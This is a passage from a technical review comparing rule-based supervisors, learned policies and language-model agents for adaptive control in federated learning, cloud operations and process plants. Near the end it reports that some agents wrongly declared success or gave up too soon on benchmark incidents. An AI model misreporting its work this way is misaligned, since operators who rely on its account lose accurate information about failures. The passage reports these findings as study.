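In the adaptive version, the server also halves $\alpha$ when the variance of the trust scores exceeds a limit, and otherwise raises it by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1.

The researchers tested the filter on radio measurements of bone at seven stages of healing, with 100 simulated clients and 500 rounds. They compared it with federated averaging, the standard method, which doesn't use trust scores.

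| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 67.4% | 0.61 |
| With the trust filter | 73.8% | 0.69 |
| With the filter and fixed smoothing ($\alpha = 0.3$) | 75.1% | 0.72 |
| With the filter and adaptive smoothing | 77.6% | 0.74 |

The variance of trust across clients fell from 0.12 with the baseline to 0.07 with adaptive smoothing. The filter itself accounts for 6.4 of the 10.2 percentage points gained, and adapting $\alpha$ for 2.5. The researchers artificially divided controlled recordings among clients rather than measuring many patients, and they simulated the unreliable behaviour. They give no range across repeated runs and left comparisons with other defences for later.

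The formulas have two weaknesses that matter for the later design. First, they measure each client's trust relative to the other clients. If three clients differ only in accuracy, at 80%, 79% and 78%, they score 1, 0.5 and 0, even though they are about equally good.

Second, the rule for $\alpha$ can keep the server from dropping a bad client. Suppose a client starts with full trust and then scores 0.4 in every round. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.3, its smoothed trust falls to 0.82 and then 0.69, so the server drops it in the second round. But an attack may also keep the variance above its limit, and then the published pseudocode halves $\alpha$ every round without a lower bound. Starting from 0.3, the client's smoothed trust levels off at about 0.84 and the server never drops it. The rule slows smoothing whenever the variance is too high, which is sensible if the cause is noise but harmful if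 it is an attack.

### The Agentic Trust Control Loop

In March 2026, Shepherd and colleagues proposed the Agentic Trust Control Loop, a supervisor for this filter. It runs on the server after the updates arrive and before the server combines them. The clients train as before and send nothing extra. The reasoning step consists of rules and, by design, uses no language models.

For each client, the loop records a trust score, how similar its update is to the others, how volatile its updates are and how consistently it takes part. For the training job as a whole, it records the trend of the global loss (the shared model's error) and the spread of the trust scores. It then assigns the job one of three states:

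| State | Condition, checked in this order | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Trust scores, volatility and loss show instability | Adapt the exclusion threshold and $\alpha$; temporarily exclude clients with low trust |
| Stabilising | Trust scores and loss show recovery | Gradually relax the threshold and $\alpha$; reinstate excluded clients |
| Normal | Neither | None |

The pseudocode starts the job in the normal state and repeats these steps in every round:

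1. Receive the clients' updates.
2. Calculate each client's similarity, volatility and participation, and update its trust score using $\alpha$.
3. Observe the loss trend and the spread of trust.
4. Set the state by the conditions in the table.
5. Carry out the actions for that state.
6. Combine the updates, giving weight to trust, and send out the new shared model.

This is only an outline of an algorithm. It does not define "instability" or "recovery", give thresholds for them, or specify whether a degraded job needs a higher or lower $\alpha$. The two tests directly use only trust, volatility and loss, though similarity and participation could affect the tests through the trust score. The server also records the spread of trust, but this has no stated use.

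The two graphs in the results section show expected results, not measured ones. One shows how the shared model should perform as attacks intensify. The other shows how much steadier the trust scores should be than with the older filter, and how much more accurate the exclusions should be. Shepherd and colleagues base these expectations on the older filter's results. No test of the loop appears to have been published by early December 2026.

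### Two gaps in the pseudocode

Step 4 sets the state from the current round's evidence alone. The pseudocode stores the old state but never uses it to choose the new one, so the loop has no hysteresis unless the undefined tests contain some. The loss trend partly reflects earlier rounds, but a recovery test that ignores the previous state can still misclassify healthy training as recovery. In the early rounds of healthy training, the loss falls steadily and trust may well rise, as they would during recovery. The loop could then relax its threshold during those rounds even though nothing had been wrong.

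The second gap concerns excluded clients. The loop reinstates them only in the stabilising state, and nothing guarantees that a job will pass through it. Suppose the server raises its threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 when trouble starts:

| Round | Signals | State | Threshold | Two suspected clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steady | Normal | 0.75 | Taking part |
| 2 | Volatile updates, rising loss | Degraded | 0.85 | Excluded |
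| 3 | Calm updates, flat loss | Normal | 0.85 | Still excluded |
| 4 | Steady | Normal | 0.85 | Still excluded |

In round 3 the instability has ended, but a flat loss may not count as recovery. If it doesn't, the job moves directly from degraded to normal, a state with no actions, so the clients stay excluded and the threshold stays high. The clients return only if a later round looks like a recovery. If they are two factories whose sensors failed for an hour, the shared model needlessly loses their data. Shepherd and colleagues describe exclusion as temporary, but the pseudocode contains no time limit. The older filter avoids this problem because it readmits each client according to that client's own trust, whatever the state of the job.

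Both gaps would close if the next state depended on the present one. A normal job could only stay normal or become degraded. A degraded job could only stay degraded or begin stabilising, which it would do once the instability had been absent for several rounds, even if the loss was flat. A stabilising job would become normal only after the server had restored its settings and reconsidered every excluded client. If instability returned first, the job would become degraded again.

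### How much of the contrast with tuning remains

The loop's main actions change two settings, an exclusion threshold and a smoothing factor. The older filter already adapts one of them in response to measurements, so both designs are what Eiben and colleagues, writing about evolutionary algorithms, called adaptive parameter control. The older rule for $\alpha$ is even a small supervisor with two unnamed states, high variance and low variance. The claim that earlier schemes treat adaptation as tuning rather than control is therefore too strong, at least for this filter, whose next action depends on its latest measurements.

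The remaining difference is how the server chooses the values. The older filter has separate rules for $\alpha$, exclusion and readmission, and none of them uses the others' conclusions. In the new loop, one diagnosis determines all the actions. Under the earlier attack that keeps the variance high, a rule that uses variance alone can't adjust its response to whether the loss is rising or steady. A supervisor that also uses the loss can. If the loss is rising, it can raise $\alpha$ so that trust falls quickly, and tighten the threshold at the same time. If the variance is high but the loss is steady, it can lower $\alpha$ and wait.

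Someone also has to tune the supervisor by setting thresholds for its instability and recovery tests and a size for each adjustment. Poor choices of these settings could do more harm than a poor choice of $\alpha$, because a wrong diagnosis makes all the actions wrong at once.

The diagnosis also depends on whether the signals differ between the cases it must distinguish. An honest factory with unusual machines may send updates that differ from the others as much as a saboteur's do. A signal that is equally likely in both cases has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. *Agentic Federated Learning* (Jarczewski, Talasso and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods based purely on thresholds often fail to make this distinction, and proposes language-model agents instead.

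### Rule-based agents with measured results

A paper of September 2026 with the same main title does have results for rules. Bhaskar, Binu and Minimol (2026), in *Agentic Federated Learning*, gave a small rule-based agent to every client and another to the server. The client's agent uses its own model's loss and accuracy from the previous round:

- It makes three training passes over its data if the loss was above 1.5, two if it was between 1.0 and 1.5, and one otherwise.
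- It skips odd-numbered rounds if its accuracy was above 75%.
- It reports a quality score of $q = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{accuracy}$.

The server's agent selects the clients with the highest quality scores and calculates the variance in the size of their updates. It chooses ordinary averaging if the variance is below 0.05, and the median, the middle value for each number in the model, if it is between 0.05 and 0.20. Above that, it chooses a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging. But the formula that updates the model is always an average weighted by $q$ and doesn't include the chosen method, so it is unclear from the paper how the server combined the updates in the experiments.

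The researchers used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Ten of the 20 clients took part in each of the 200 rounds. The second column below covers runs in which the clients held different mixtures of classes, and the third covers runs in which some clients had partly false labels. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that keeps each client's model close to the shared one.

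| Accuracy | Similar data | Different mixtures | Some false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 78.5% | 64.2% | 52.7% |
| FedProx | 79.1% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Client agents only | 80.3% | 70.1% | 58.4% |
| Server agent only | 81.0% | 71.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 83.2% | 74.9% | 63.8% |

With both kinds of agent, clients also sent 18% fewer updates than with federated averaging. Accuracy improved most under the worst conditions, by 11.1 points with false labels compared with 4.7 when clients had similar data. Bhaskar and colleagues report that the differences they tested are statistically significant, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.031, but each test is based on only three runs.

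The comparison does not show that adaptation caused the gain. Neither baseline filters out bad clients, and the researchers did not test a server that always uses the median or the trimmed mean. They also don't give the number of training passes in the baselines, so some of the improvement could come from extra training.

These agents fit the fourth view less well than their name suggests, because each rule reacts to one measurement and none infers a named state of the whole job. The rules also lack hysteresis, so a variance that wavers around 0.20 would make the server switch methods every round. They can also work against each other. Clients with accurate models skip odd rounds, which leaves the server with a worse selection in those rounds. The quality score is a weak defence because it depends on each client's self-reported accuracy. Even with honest reporting, a client with 20% accuracy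 scores 0.6, compared with 0.9 for a client with 80% accuracy.

### A controller that chooses the next piece of evidence

The same design has had a fuller test in drug research. *From Retrieval to Reasoning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PhenoAIR, which predicts how a drug works from microscope images of treated cells. Many unrelated drugs make cells look alike, for example by poisoning them, so PhenoAIR treats each match with a known drug as uncertain evidence, whereas a simple program would copy the labels of the closest matches.

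One language-model agent assesses the evidence from the images, and another assesses the evidence from the drug's chemistry. Both record their findings in a shared table of the evidence for and against each possible mechanism. A rule-based controller then chooses the next action from a fixed list that includes retrieving more matches, checking a particular candidate and stopping. Its choice depends on signals such as how reliable the image evidence is, whether the two agents agree, and whether the previous action changed the table. The controller only chooses actions, while another language model makes the final choice of mechanism, which fixed checks can reject.

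With GPT-5.1 as the language model, PhenoAIR was right for 62.6% of 200 compounds that had reliable reference data, against 50.0% for a fixed sequence of steps with the same tools. On 600 compounds with noisier data, the figures were 45.6% and 31.7%. The gain can't be attributed to the controller alone, because the fixed sequence also lacked the shared table and the reliability estimates, and no experiment removed only the controller. The controller's effect on token use is easier to see. An average case used about 170,000 input tokens (word fragments), while an easy one stopped at around 90,000, still far more than the fixed sequence's 11,000.

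Chen and colleagues also had a language model propose new controller rules after studying failures on a small development set. An early rule stopped a case when the image evidence was unreliable and the chemistry strongly favoured another mechanism. It fired too often and ended cases that further checking would have solved, so the next revision disabled it. Later revisions waited until all the evidence was in before concluding that no mechanism in the reference data had enough support. On a test where half the drugs worked by mechanisms missing from the reference data, revising the rules and the instructions for the final choice raised accuracy from 66.0% to 79.4%. On the 600 noisier compounds, the same procedure did not improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The researchers think the failures there were too varied for rules learned from a few examples to carry over.

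## The fifth view: language models as the reasoning step, and how they compare with rules

PhenoAIR uses rules to decide when its language models run and what they work on. People who hold the fifth view would have a language model make those decisions too, and would use rules mainly to check the result.

The case for language models begins with the work of writing rules. Kara, Mate and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, a 2026 comparison from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, grant that expert-written rules are predictable and offer strong guarantees. But such rules take a lot of work to write and maintain, and they are hard to revise when conditions keep changing or no expert is available. Suppose a payment service fails because a security certificate has expired. A supervisor that monitors latency and error rates can classify the service as degraded,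 but its rule table probably has no entry for certificates. The log may contain a sentence giving the cause, which a language model can use because its training text included many accounts of similar failures.

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys what language models could do in each part of the MAPE-K loop. In Monitor, they can turn free-form logs into structured records. In Analyze and Plan, they can use manuals written for people, and several models with different roles can examine a problem from different perspectives. They can also build the Knowledge store from a written description of the system, infer users' preferences from their comments, and explain a decision to an operator. The survey found few papers on the subject at the leading conferences on self-adaptive systems, so it relies largely on work from neighbouring fields and is better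 evidence of what people might try than of what works.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) make a narrower case for language models in industrial plants. They would use one when faults are described in ordinary language, when recovery means trading off several continuous settings, when operators need to read the reasons, or when engineers expect to keep adding new faults and equipment. They don't want it to replace ordinary controllers, path-finding algorithms or safety checks.

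### Learned policies, an earlier way to avoid writing rules

Engineers had already tried having programs learn the rules. Gheibi, Weyns and Quin (2021), in *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 109 papers on MAPE loops with a learning component. Most used learning to update adaptation rules and policies or to manage resources. One of the main methods was reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that pay off. A common version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after every step:

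$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the estimate for adding a server at a busy time is 10. The program adds one, earns 4, and reaches a state where its estimate for the best action is 20. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for adding a server rises to $10 + 0.1 \times (4 + 18 - 10) = 11.2$. One system in the review combined Q-learning with fuzzy control, which works with graded conditions such as "fairly busy". It used the combination to improve the rules for adding and removing cloud servers while the service ran.

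A trained table of this kind answers almost instantly and, once learning stops, always gives the same answer in the same state, but training it is difficult. Vyas and Gill's group lists three reasons why process plants have been slow to adopt reinforcement learning: it needs very many trials, the result transfers poorly to other plants, and people have to design the reward carefully. A language model can start work on a new system without this training, but each of its decisions is slower and more expensive.

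### One decision in two architectures

Kara and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model. In the embedded design, the model replaces only Analyze and Plan, while ordinary code still monitors the system and executes changes. In the agentic design, the model runs the whole loop. It receives a general instruction and five tools for reading the system's status, calculating its metrics, looking up its history, carrying out an adaptation and skipping an adaptation.

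They illustrate both with a robot crossing a grid. The robot is heading north at full speed with an obstacle close ahead. East is open, south and west are closed, and the goal is five squares away.

| Step | Embedded in MAPE-K | Agent running the whole loop |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Code writes the direction, speed, surroundings and distance into a fixed template | The model calls the tools for status and metrics |
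| Analysis | One prompt asks whether the robot must adapt, and the model answers "True" | The model looks up the last two steps and finds that the distance has fallen from 7 to 6 to 5 |
| Plan | Another prompt lists the permitted actions, and the model answers: slow down, keep heading north | The model chooses to slow down and keep heading north |
| Check | Code confirms that the answer has the right form and breaks no limit | The tool checks the action against the same kind of limits |
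| Action | Code sends the commands | The tool sends the commands and reports success |

If the answer is unusable, the loop skips adaptation for that round. The checks cover only the answer's form and whether it stays within the system's limits, so this plan passes even though it keeps the robot heading towards an obstacle when the way east is open. The embedded design makes such a choice easier to investigate because engineers can record the analysis and the plan separately. With the agent, they have to reconstruct both from a longer series of tool calls and comments.

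### The Karlsruhe comparison

The researchers tested both designs on two simulated systems with conflicting goals. DeltaIoT is a network of wireless sensors that should lose few data packets and use little energy. Malware Infection is a computer network in which cutting links slows the spread of malware but leaves the machines less connected. The language models were Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, all small open models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. The baselines were hand-written expert rules, random actions and no adaptation. Each combination ran ten times.

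| | Expert rules | Agent using Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT: packets lost | 11.4% | 6.5% |
| DeltaIoT: energy used | 18.4 | 20.6 |
| Malware: healthy machines | 81% | about 90% |
| Malware: network density | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The agent was better on one goal and worse on the other in both tests, so which approach is better depends on how much each goal matters. On DeltaIoT, the agent's result is preferable only if avoiding one percentage point of packet loss is worth more than 2.2/4.9, or about 0.45, units of energy. The experiment did not include a way to weigh the two goals. Low packet loss is easy to achieve if energy use is ignored, since the network lost fewer packets when left alone than with either the rules or the agent, but used a lot of energy. The expert rules are one compromise, which favours saving energy, and different thresholds might have produced a result much like the agent's.

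Kara and colleagues conclude that a language model is not a direct replacement for well-made rules but can be used where no expert rules exist. The embedded design only partly fits that purpose, because its prompts included examples from runs of the expert's rules. The researchers also noticed that the choice of examples seemed to affect the answers strongly.

### POLARIS, with a language model above fast rules

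Gat's three-layer robots had a slow planner above a fast controller, and a language model can take the planner's place. Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, built such a system and tested it on SWIM, a simulated website with up to three servers. The site has a "dimmer", which sets how often pages include optional content. They give this example of how the parts work together:

1. The average response time reaches 900 milliseconds, above the limit of 750. A fixed rule immediately lowers the dimmer to 70%.
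2. Once the site has stabilised, the language model looks up recent events and finds that heavy load caused the spike.
3. It considers adding a server. A statistical model of the site predicts that response times would then stay below the limit even with the dimmer at 100%.
4. A checker confirms that the plan needs no more than three servers, and the system starts the new one.
5. A second language model later reviews the records and sees that trouble tends to follow when server use approaches 80%. It lowers the danger level in the first model's instructions from 90% to 80%.

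Step 5 is parameter tuning, although the setting is now a number in a prompt.

SWIM combines speed, content and the number of servers into one utility score. Cobra is a model predictive controller, and PLA plans ahead while allowing for the time a new server takes to start.

| Method | Late responses | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Better of SWIM's two built-in rule sets | 28.8% | 2,647 |
| PLA | 0.6% | 5,306 |
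| Cobra | 3.3% | 5,378 |
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2% | 5,445 |
| POLARIS with GPT-OSS 20B | 5.4% | 5,406 |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.0% | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5,093 |

POLARIS easily beat the built-in rules, but these are a weak baseline. Its best version scored 1.3% higher than Cobra but had nearly twice the share of late responses, and two of its four versions scored lower than both Cobra and PLA. Pandey and colleagues took the Cobra and PLA figures from an earlier study instead of rerunning the controllers. All the scores come from one recording of web traffic, so a 1.3% gap is too small to show that one method is better. The result is still notable because Cobra and PLA depend on mathematical models that experts prepare in advance.

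The fixed rules in POLARIS made a difference far larger than that gap. In a version that used Gemini 2.0 Flash and supplied background information automatically, removing the fast rules lowered the score from 5,273 to 4,581 and doubled the share of late responses.

POLARIS was also tested on SWITCH, where the manager chooses among image-recognition programs that differ in speed and accuracy. Its median response time was 0.096 seconds, compared with 0.132 for an earlier adaptive method called AdaMLS, and it changed programs 112 times instead of 865. However, the average confidence of its detections was also lower, at 0.688 compared with 0.729, so part of the speed gain may have come from choosing less accurate programs.

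### Heaters, tanks and reactors

Process plants offer a stronger baseline, the PID controller. It adds a term for how quickly the error is changing to the PI controllers that IBM used, and it has long been a standard way to hold a temperature or a flow at its target. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had language models set the power of two small heaters to keep the average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of the heaters.

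| Controller | Average error, real heaters | Average error, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.76° | 0.21° |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.03° | 0.62° |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 0.82° |
| GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 1.29° |
| Llama 3.2 | not tested | 1.88° |

PID was more accurate in both settings, and in simulation its error was a third of the best language model's, although the paper calls the performance similar. Some of the models' mistakes were elementary. One answer gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and another left out the heat lost to the room. In one series of predictions, the error grew to 3.3 degrees after 30 seconds. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do the physics correctly. Even so, there would be little room for improvement on this task, because a PID controller already does it well with almost no computation.

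Vyas and Mercangöz also asked models to find a path from a faulty state to normal operation in randomly generated diagrams with 4 to 25 states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path within five corrections. But an ordinary path-finding algorithm solves such problems exactly, and the researchers needed the shortest paths to score the models' answers. The test therefore measures only a model's ability to follow a diagram, and leaves open whether a plant would benefit from using a language model.

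In a June 2026 follow-up, Vyas and Gill's group gave the language model a more suitable task. PID controllers kept running a simulated chemical reactor, and the model changed their targets when a fault made the old ones unreachable. In one case, deposits on the cooling surface slowed heat removal. The temperature kept rising although the cooling valve was near its limit, so the temperature controller could do no more. The model reduced the flow of ingredients, so the reaction produced less heat but also less product.

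GPT-4.1-mini produced a valid recovery in 28 of 30 reactor runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. On a simulated mixing plant with five kinds of fault, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The paper reports totals of 60 and 51 out of 60, which appear to include ten runs without a fault.) The models received the fault's identity, so the experiment tested recovery and not diagnosis.

Neither test compared the model with another controller. On the mixing plant, a simple program would probably have done at least as well, because the plant's database already listed which pumps and valves belong to each state. In the scenario with a weakened pump, GPT-4o-mini added to that list by repeatedly switching on the main pump, although the plan had already ruled this out, and 71 of its 184 commands were unnecessary. The reactor needed more judgement, but an engineer could still have written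 a rule that reduces the feed when the cooling valve is near its limit and the temperature is still rising. The tests don't show whether the model would beat such a rule on known faults, or help with faults that nobody had anticipated.

### Diagnosing and repairing cloud services

Site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running, suits language models better than controlling heaters does. The evidence includes logs, program code and configuration files, and a service can fail in thousands of ways. Scores have risen quickly. *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025) reported that agents using leading models of the time resolved 11.4% of its site reliability incidents. In May 2026, every leading model still scored below 50% on *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026), a newer test that covers only diagnosis.

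*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) also reports results for repair. It tested each agent three times on each of 90 faults created in live test services, using models from early 2026. Stratus is an agent built for this work, while Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents. The last column shows results with brief, unrelated disturbances added.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with disturbances |
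|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The disturbances did damage because the agents settled on the first plausible anomaly. Some found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

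Unfamiliar kinds of failure were harder still. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of problems taken from older benchmarks, but its success rate was only 28.2% on 13 problems of new kinds. In one new kind, a disk occasionally failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run, and neither checked the disk. In another, a brief overload made requests time out, and the retries kept the service overloaded after the original cause had gone. The agents could usually identify the application's part in this feedback, but none identified both conditions that sustained it. These results weaken the claim that language models cope with failures that no rule was written for, at least for models of that generation.

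SREGym has no rule-based system for comparison, but *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does. Its September 2026 test ran for 90 minutes, with about 60 faults in the first hour and around six active at a time. Each fault lasted between 4 and 12 minutes. Every two minutes, the agent had up to 110 seconds to read the alerts and act. For each fault, it earned a third of a point for each of three steps, completed in order: linking an alert to the fault, locating the cause, and repairing the fault in time.

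The rule-based program, Runbook, scored 33.5 out of 100. Only Keep-agent beat it, scoring 41.3 with Kimi K2.5. Keep-agent uses rules to group the alerts and calls a language model once per round to diagnose the fault and plan a repair. With GPT-5.6 Luna as its model, it scored 31.3, slightly below Runbook. Systems that left more of the work to the language model scored between 3.7 and 28.0.

No method was good at repair. The best methods, including Runbook, repaired 2.4% of the faults before they ended. In one case, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the test system rejected. It then found the correct repair two minutes before the fault ended, too late for it to take effect.

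The score does not count failed or slow requests, which Tian and colleagues measured separately against a run in which nobody intervened. Runbook raised the number of such requests by 11%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine language-model methods lowered it, by up to 23%. With Kimi K2.5, four of the same nine raised it by at least 24%. A high diagnosis score is therefore weak evidence that users are better off.

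The researchers wrote both the faults and the Runbook rules, so the rules may fit the test better than a company's rules would fit its own failures. The conditions were also deliberately harsh. A simple agent that scored 25.4 in the full test scored 38.9 in shorter runs with only five faults. The budget was under $8 a run, so the results don't show what the most expensive models could do.

### Delay

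Rules in the Karlsruhe study took about 2 milliseconds to choose an action. The embedded language models took 1 to 9 seconds, and the agents took 11 to 45. POLARIS took 7.6 seconds to make a decision. On the real heaters, the average wait was 34 seconds and the longest was 73. The heaters kept running during the wait, so the temperature no longer matched the reading the model had started from. This led to more corrections and longer waits.

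Whether a delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. As an illustration, suppose they change at random, on average once every $T$ seconds. The probability that the condition still holds after a decision that takes $d$ seconds is

$$P = e^{-d/T}$$

If a decision takes 34 seconds and conditions change at random, the chance that they stay the same until the decision is made is 94% when changes come every ten minutes on average and 57% when they come every minute. Delay is a minor problem for POLARIS because a new server takes 60 seconds to start and fixed rules handle emergencies. Vyas and Gill's group accepts that its method is too slow for processes that need a response within milliseconds.

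A smaller model trained for one task can also reduce the delay. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) ran a MAPE loop around a question-answering assistant for NVIDIA's staff, with people helping to analyse its failures. The assistant had used a 70-billion-parameter model to send each question to the right source. The team replaced it with an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the task, which was 96% accurate and responded 70% faster. But choosing among seven sources is a much narrower task than repairing a network.

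### Cost

Providers usually charge for language models by the token, and harder tasks use more tokens. A decision in POLARIS took between 8,000 and 18,000 input tokens, depending on the model. Agents in SREGym used between 400,000 and 2 million tokens per incident. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), whose 20 tasks involve repairing real open-source software, reports an average of 4 million tokens and 68 steps per attempt. Token use can also grow with the size of the system. The Malware Infection prompt lists the connections between pairs of machines, so doubling the number of machines makes it roughly four times as long.

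Higher spending did not bring better results in SRE-Marathon. With Kimi K2.5, Keep-agent had the top score and cost $0.72 a run, while Codex cost $4.45 and scored 8.1.

Supporters reply that rules also take experts' time, which these comparisons leave out. This is fair, but the language-model systems needed experts too. The process-plant agents relied on a detailed database of equipment, faults and permitted actions, and their designers call the effort of building it a key limitation. POLARIS needed prompts, connections to the managed system and a set of fast rules. None of these studies measured the hours of expert work each approach required.

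### Following instructions

The language models often proposed actions that their instructions or the system's limits ruled out. Kara and colleagues counted the share of proposed actions that their checks rejected:

| | DeltaIoT | Malware Infection |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 39.5% | 70.5% |
| Embedded Qwen | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Embedded Ministral | 42.4% | 61.8% |
| Embedded Gemma | 60.0% | 77.2% |
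| Qwen agent | 10.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral agent | 34.5% | 86.3% |

On Malware Infection, both agents had a higher share of invalid proposals than a program acting at random. They proposed only about one action per step, usually to remove a link that a machine needed to stay connected. On DeltaIoT, all of Gemma's invalid proposals were attempts to raise a transmitter's power above its maximum. The researchers suggest showing the limit beside each reading, listing only the actions currently possible, and telling the model why a proposal was rejected and letting it try once more. They did not test these changes.

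Better models make fewer mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini made none of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes on the mixing plant. In the path-finding test, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters kept proposing routes that the checker had already rejected, despite instructions to avoid them, and it solved only 30% of the largest diagrams. The Karlsruhe figures come from small models, so the problem is probably smaller for the best current ones, but the figures apply to companies that want to run a small model on their own machines.

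### Repeatability

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so it may solve a problem in one run and fail in the next. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o-mini found a valid recovery in four of ten runs. GPT-4.1-mini found one in all ten, usually after about two corrections.

Pandey and colleagues reply that good design makes the system as a whole dependable. They ran one configuration of POLARIS three times with very similar results, and describe its behaviour as deterministic at the system level. The similar totals suggest that average performance is stable, but they don't show that the system made the same decisions each time, which an engineer needs to reproduce a failure.

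### Whether the explanations can be trusted

An explanation helps an operator only if it is correct and the evidence supports it. Kara and colleagues credit the embedded design with being easier to explain, but they did not measure this. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) comes closer to a test. It gave eleven language models 754 recorded faults and checked whether they had gathered the evidence for their conclusions. Models could name the right component and fault type without gathering all the evidence needed to support the diagnosis.

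Agents can also be wrong about whether they have finished. IBM and UC Berkeley examined 310 records of agents working on ITBench incidents, using a list of failure types that includes giving up too soon and wrongly declaring success. In SREGym, agents repaired between 22% and 62% of the failures they had misdiagnosed, sometimes by applying the usual remedy for a familiar symptom. The service recovers in such cases, but anyone who relies on the agent's diagnosis to prevent the next failure will fix the wrong thing.

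## Does reading signals together beat reacting to each one?

Supervisors and language-model agents both look at several signals before they act. A simpler design gives each signal its own rule, such as "add a server when processor use passes 80%", and runs the rules side by side. Separate rules are easier to build and check, so reading signals together must bring enough benefit to justify the extra complexity.

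People who favour separate rules expect every serious fault to push at least one signal well outside its usual range. If one rule's action disturbs another signal, they expect that signal's own rule to correct it. People who favour reading signals together expect some faults to show only in the relation between signals. They also expect the same value of a signal to require different actions at different times. High latency, for example, may come from an overload or a broken database, and each needs a different response.

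Adaptive thresholds address another problem, changes in normal behaviour. A large payment may be suspicious in an ordinary week but typical during the holidays, so *Catching Every Ripple* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) continually recalibrates its alarm threshold from recent data. It applies that threshold to a single score that a neural network computes from all the signals together, so adaptive thresholds and joint reading can be combined. A test that compares a joint detector with fixed thresholds therefore can't show whether joint reading or adaptation made the difference.

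### Two settings and two signals on an Apache server

In 2002, Diao and colleagues tried to hold an Apache server's processor and memory use at chosen targets by adjusting the connection limit and the idle timeout, the same two settings their later AutoTune agents adjusted. A longer timeout leaves more worker processes waiting for their users, so processor use falls.

The test bed was one server with an 800 MHz processor and 256 megabytes of memory, plus client machines that simulated visitors. The heavy workload had 20 new sessions per second and the light workload had two. The researchers rewrote parts of Apache so that a program could change both settings while the server ran. With the limit fixed at 450 connections and the timeout at six seconds, processor use was 35% under the light workload and 50% under the heavy one, while memory use hardly changed.

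To fit their models, they moved the settings up and down in slow waves under the heavy workload. The connection limit swung around 600 every 500 seconds, and the timeout swung around 11 seconds every 1,200. For the separate models they varied one setting and held the other at its middle value. With $c$ for processor use, $m$ for memory use, $t$ for the timeout and $n$ for the connection limit, all measured from a normal operating point, they found

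$$c_{k+1} = 0.595\,c_k - 0.0138\,t_k, \qquad m_{k+1} = 0.485\,m_k + 0.000363\,n_k$$

where each step $k$ lasts five seconds. For the joint model they varied both settings at once:

$$\begin{bmatrix} c_{k+1} \\ m_{k+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.537 & -0.109 \\ -0.0256 & 0.630 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} c_k \\ m_k \end{bmatrix} + 10^{-4} \begin{bmatrix} -84.5 & 4.39 \\ -2.48 & 2.81 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} t_k \\ n_k \end{bmatrix}$$

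Solving for the values at which $c$ and $m$ stop changing gives the lasting effect of each setting, in percentage points:

| Change | Processor use | Memory use |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more connections allowed | +7.8 | +7.1 |
| Timeout one second longer | −1.8 | +0.06 |

The separate processor model leaves out the 7.8 points. It still explained 93.4% of the variation in its own data ($R^2$ = 0.934), but only because the connection limit did not change there. When both settings varied, its $R^2$ fell to 0.783, while the joint model's was 0.915.

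The separate and joint models also give different predictions of which targets the server can reach. The researchers considered four pairs of targets. The separate models predicted that all four were reachable within the range of settings already tried, but the joint model predicted that only two were. Of the other two, 30% processor use with 70% memory use needed a timeout of about 30 seconds, and the server reached it when the researchers allowed longer timeouts. The pair of 80% processor use with 40% memory use needed an impossible timeout of −10 seconds, and experiments confirmed that the server could not reach it. An administrator who relied on the separate models could therefore have set a target that no controller could meet.

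### Why two separate controllers worked anyway

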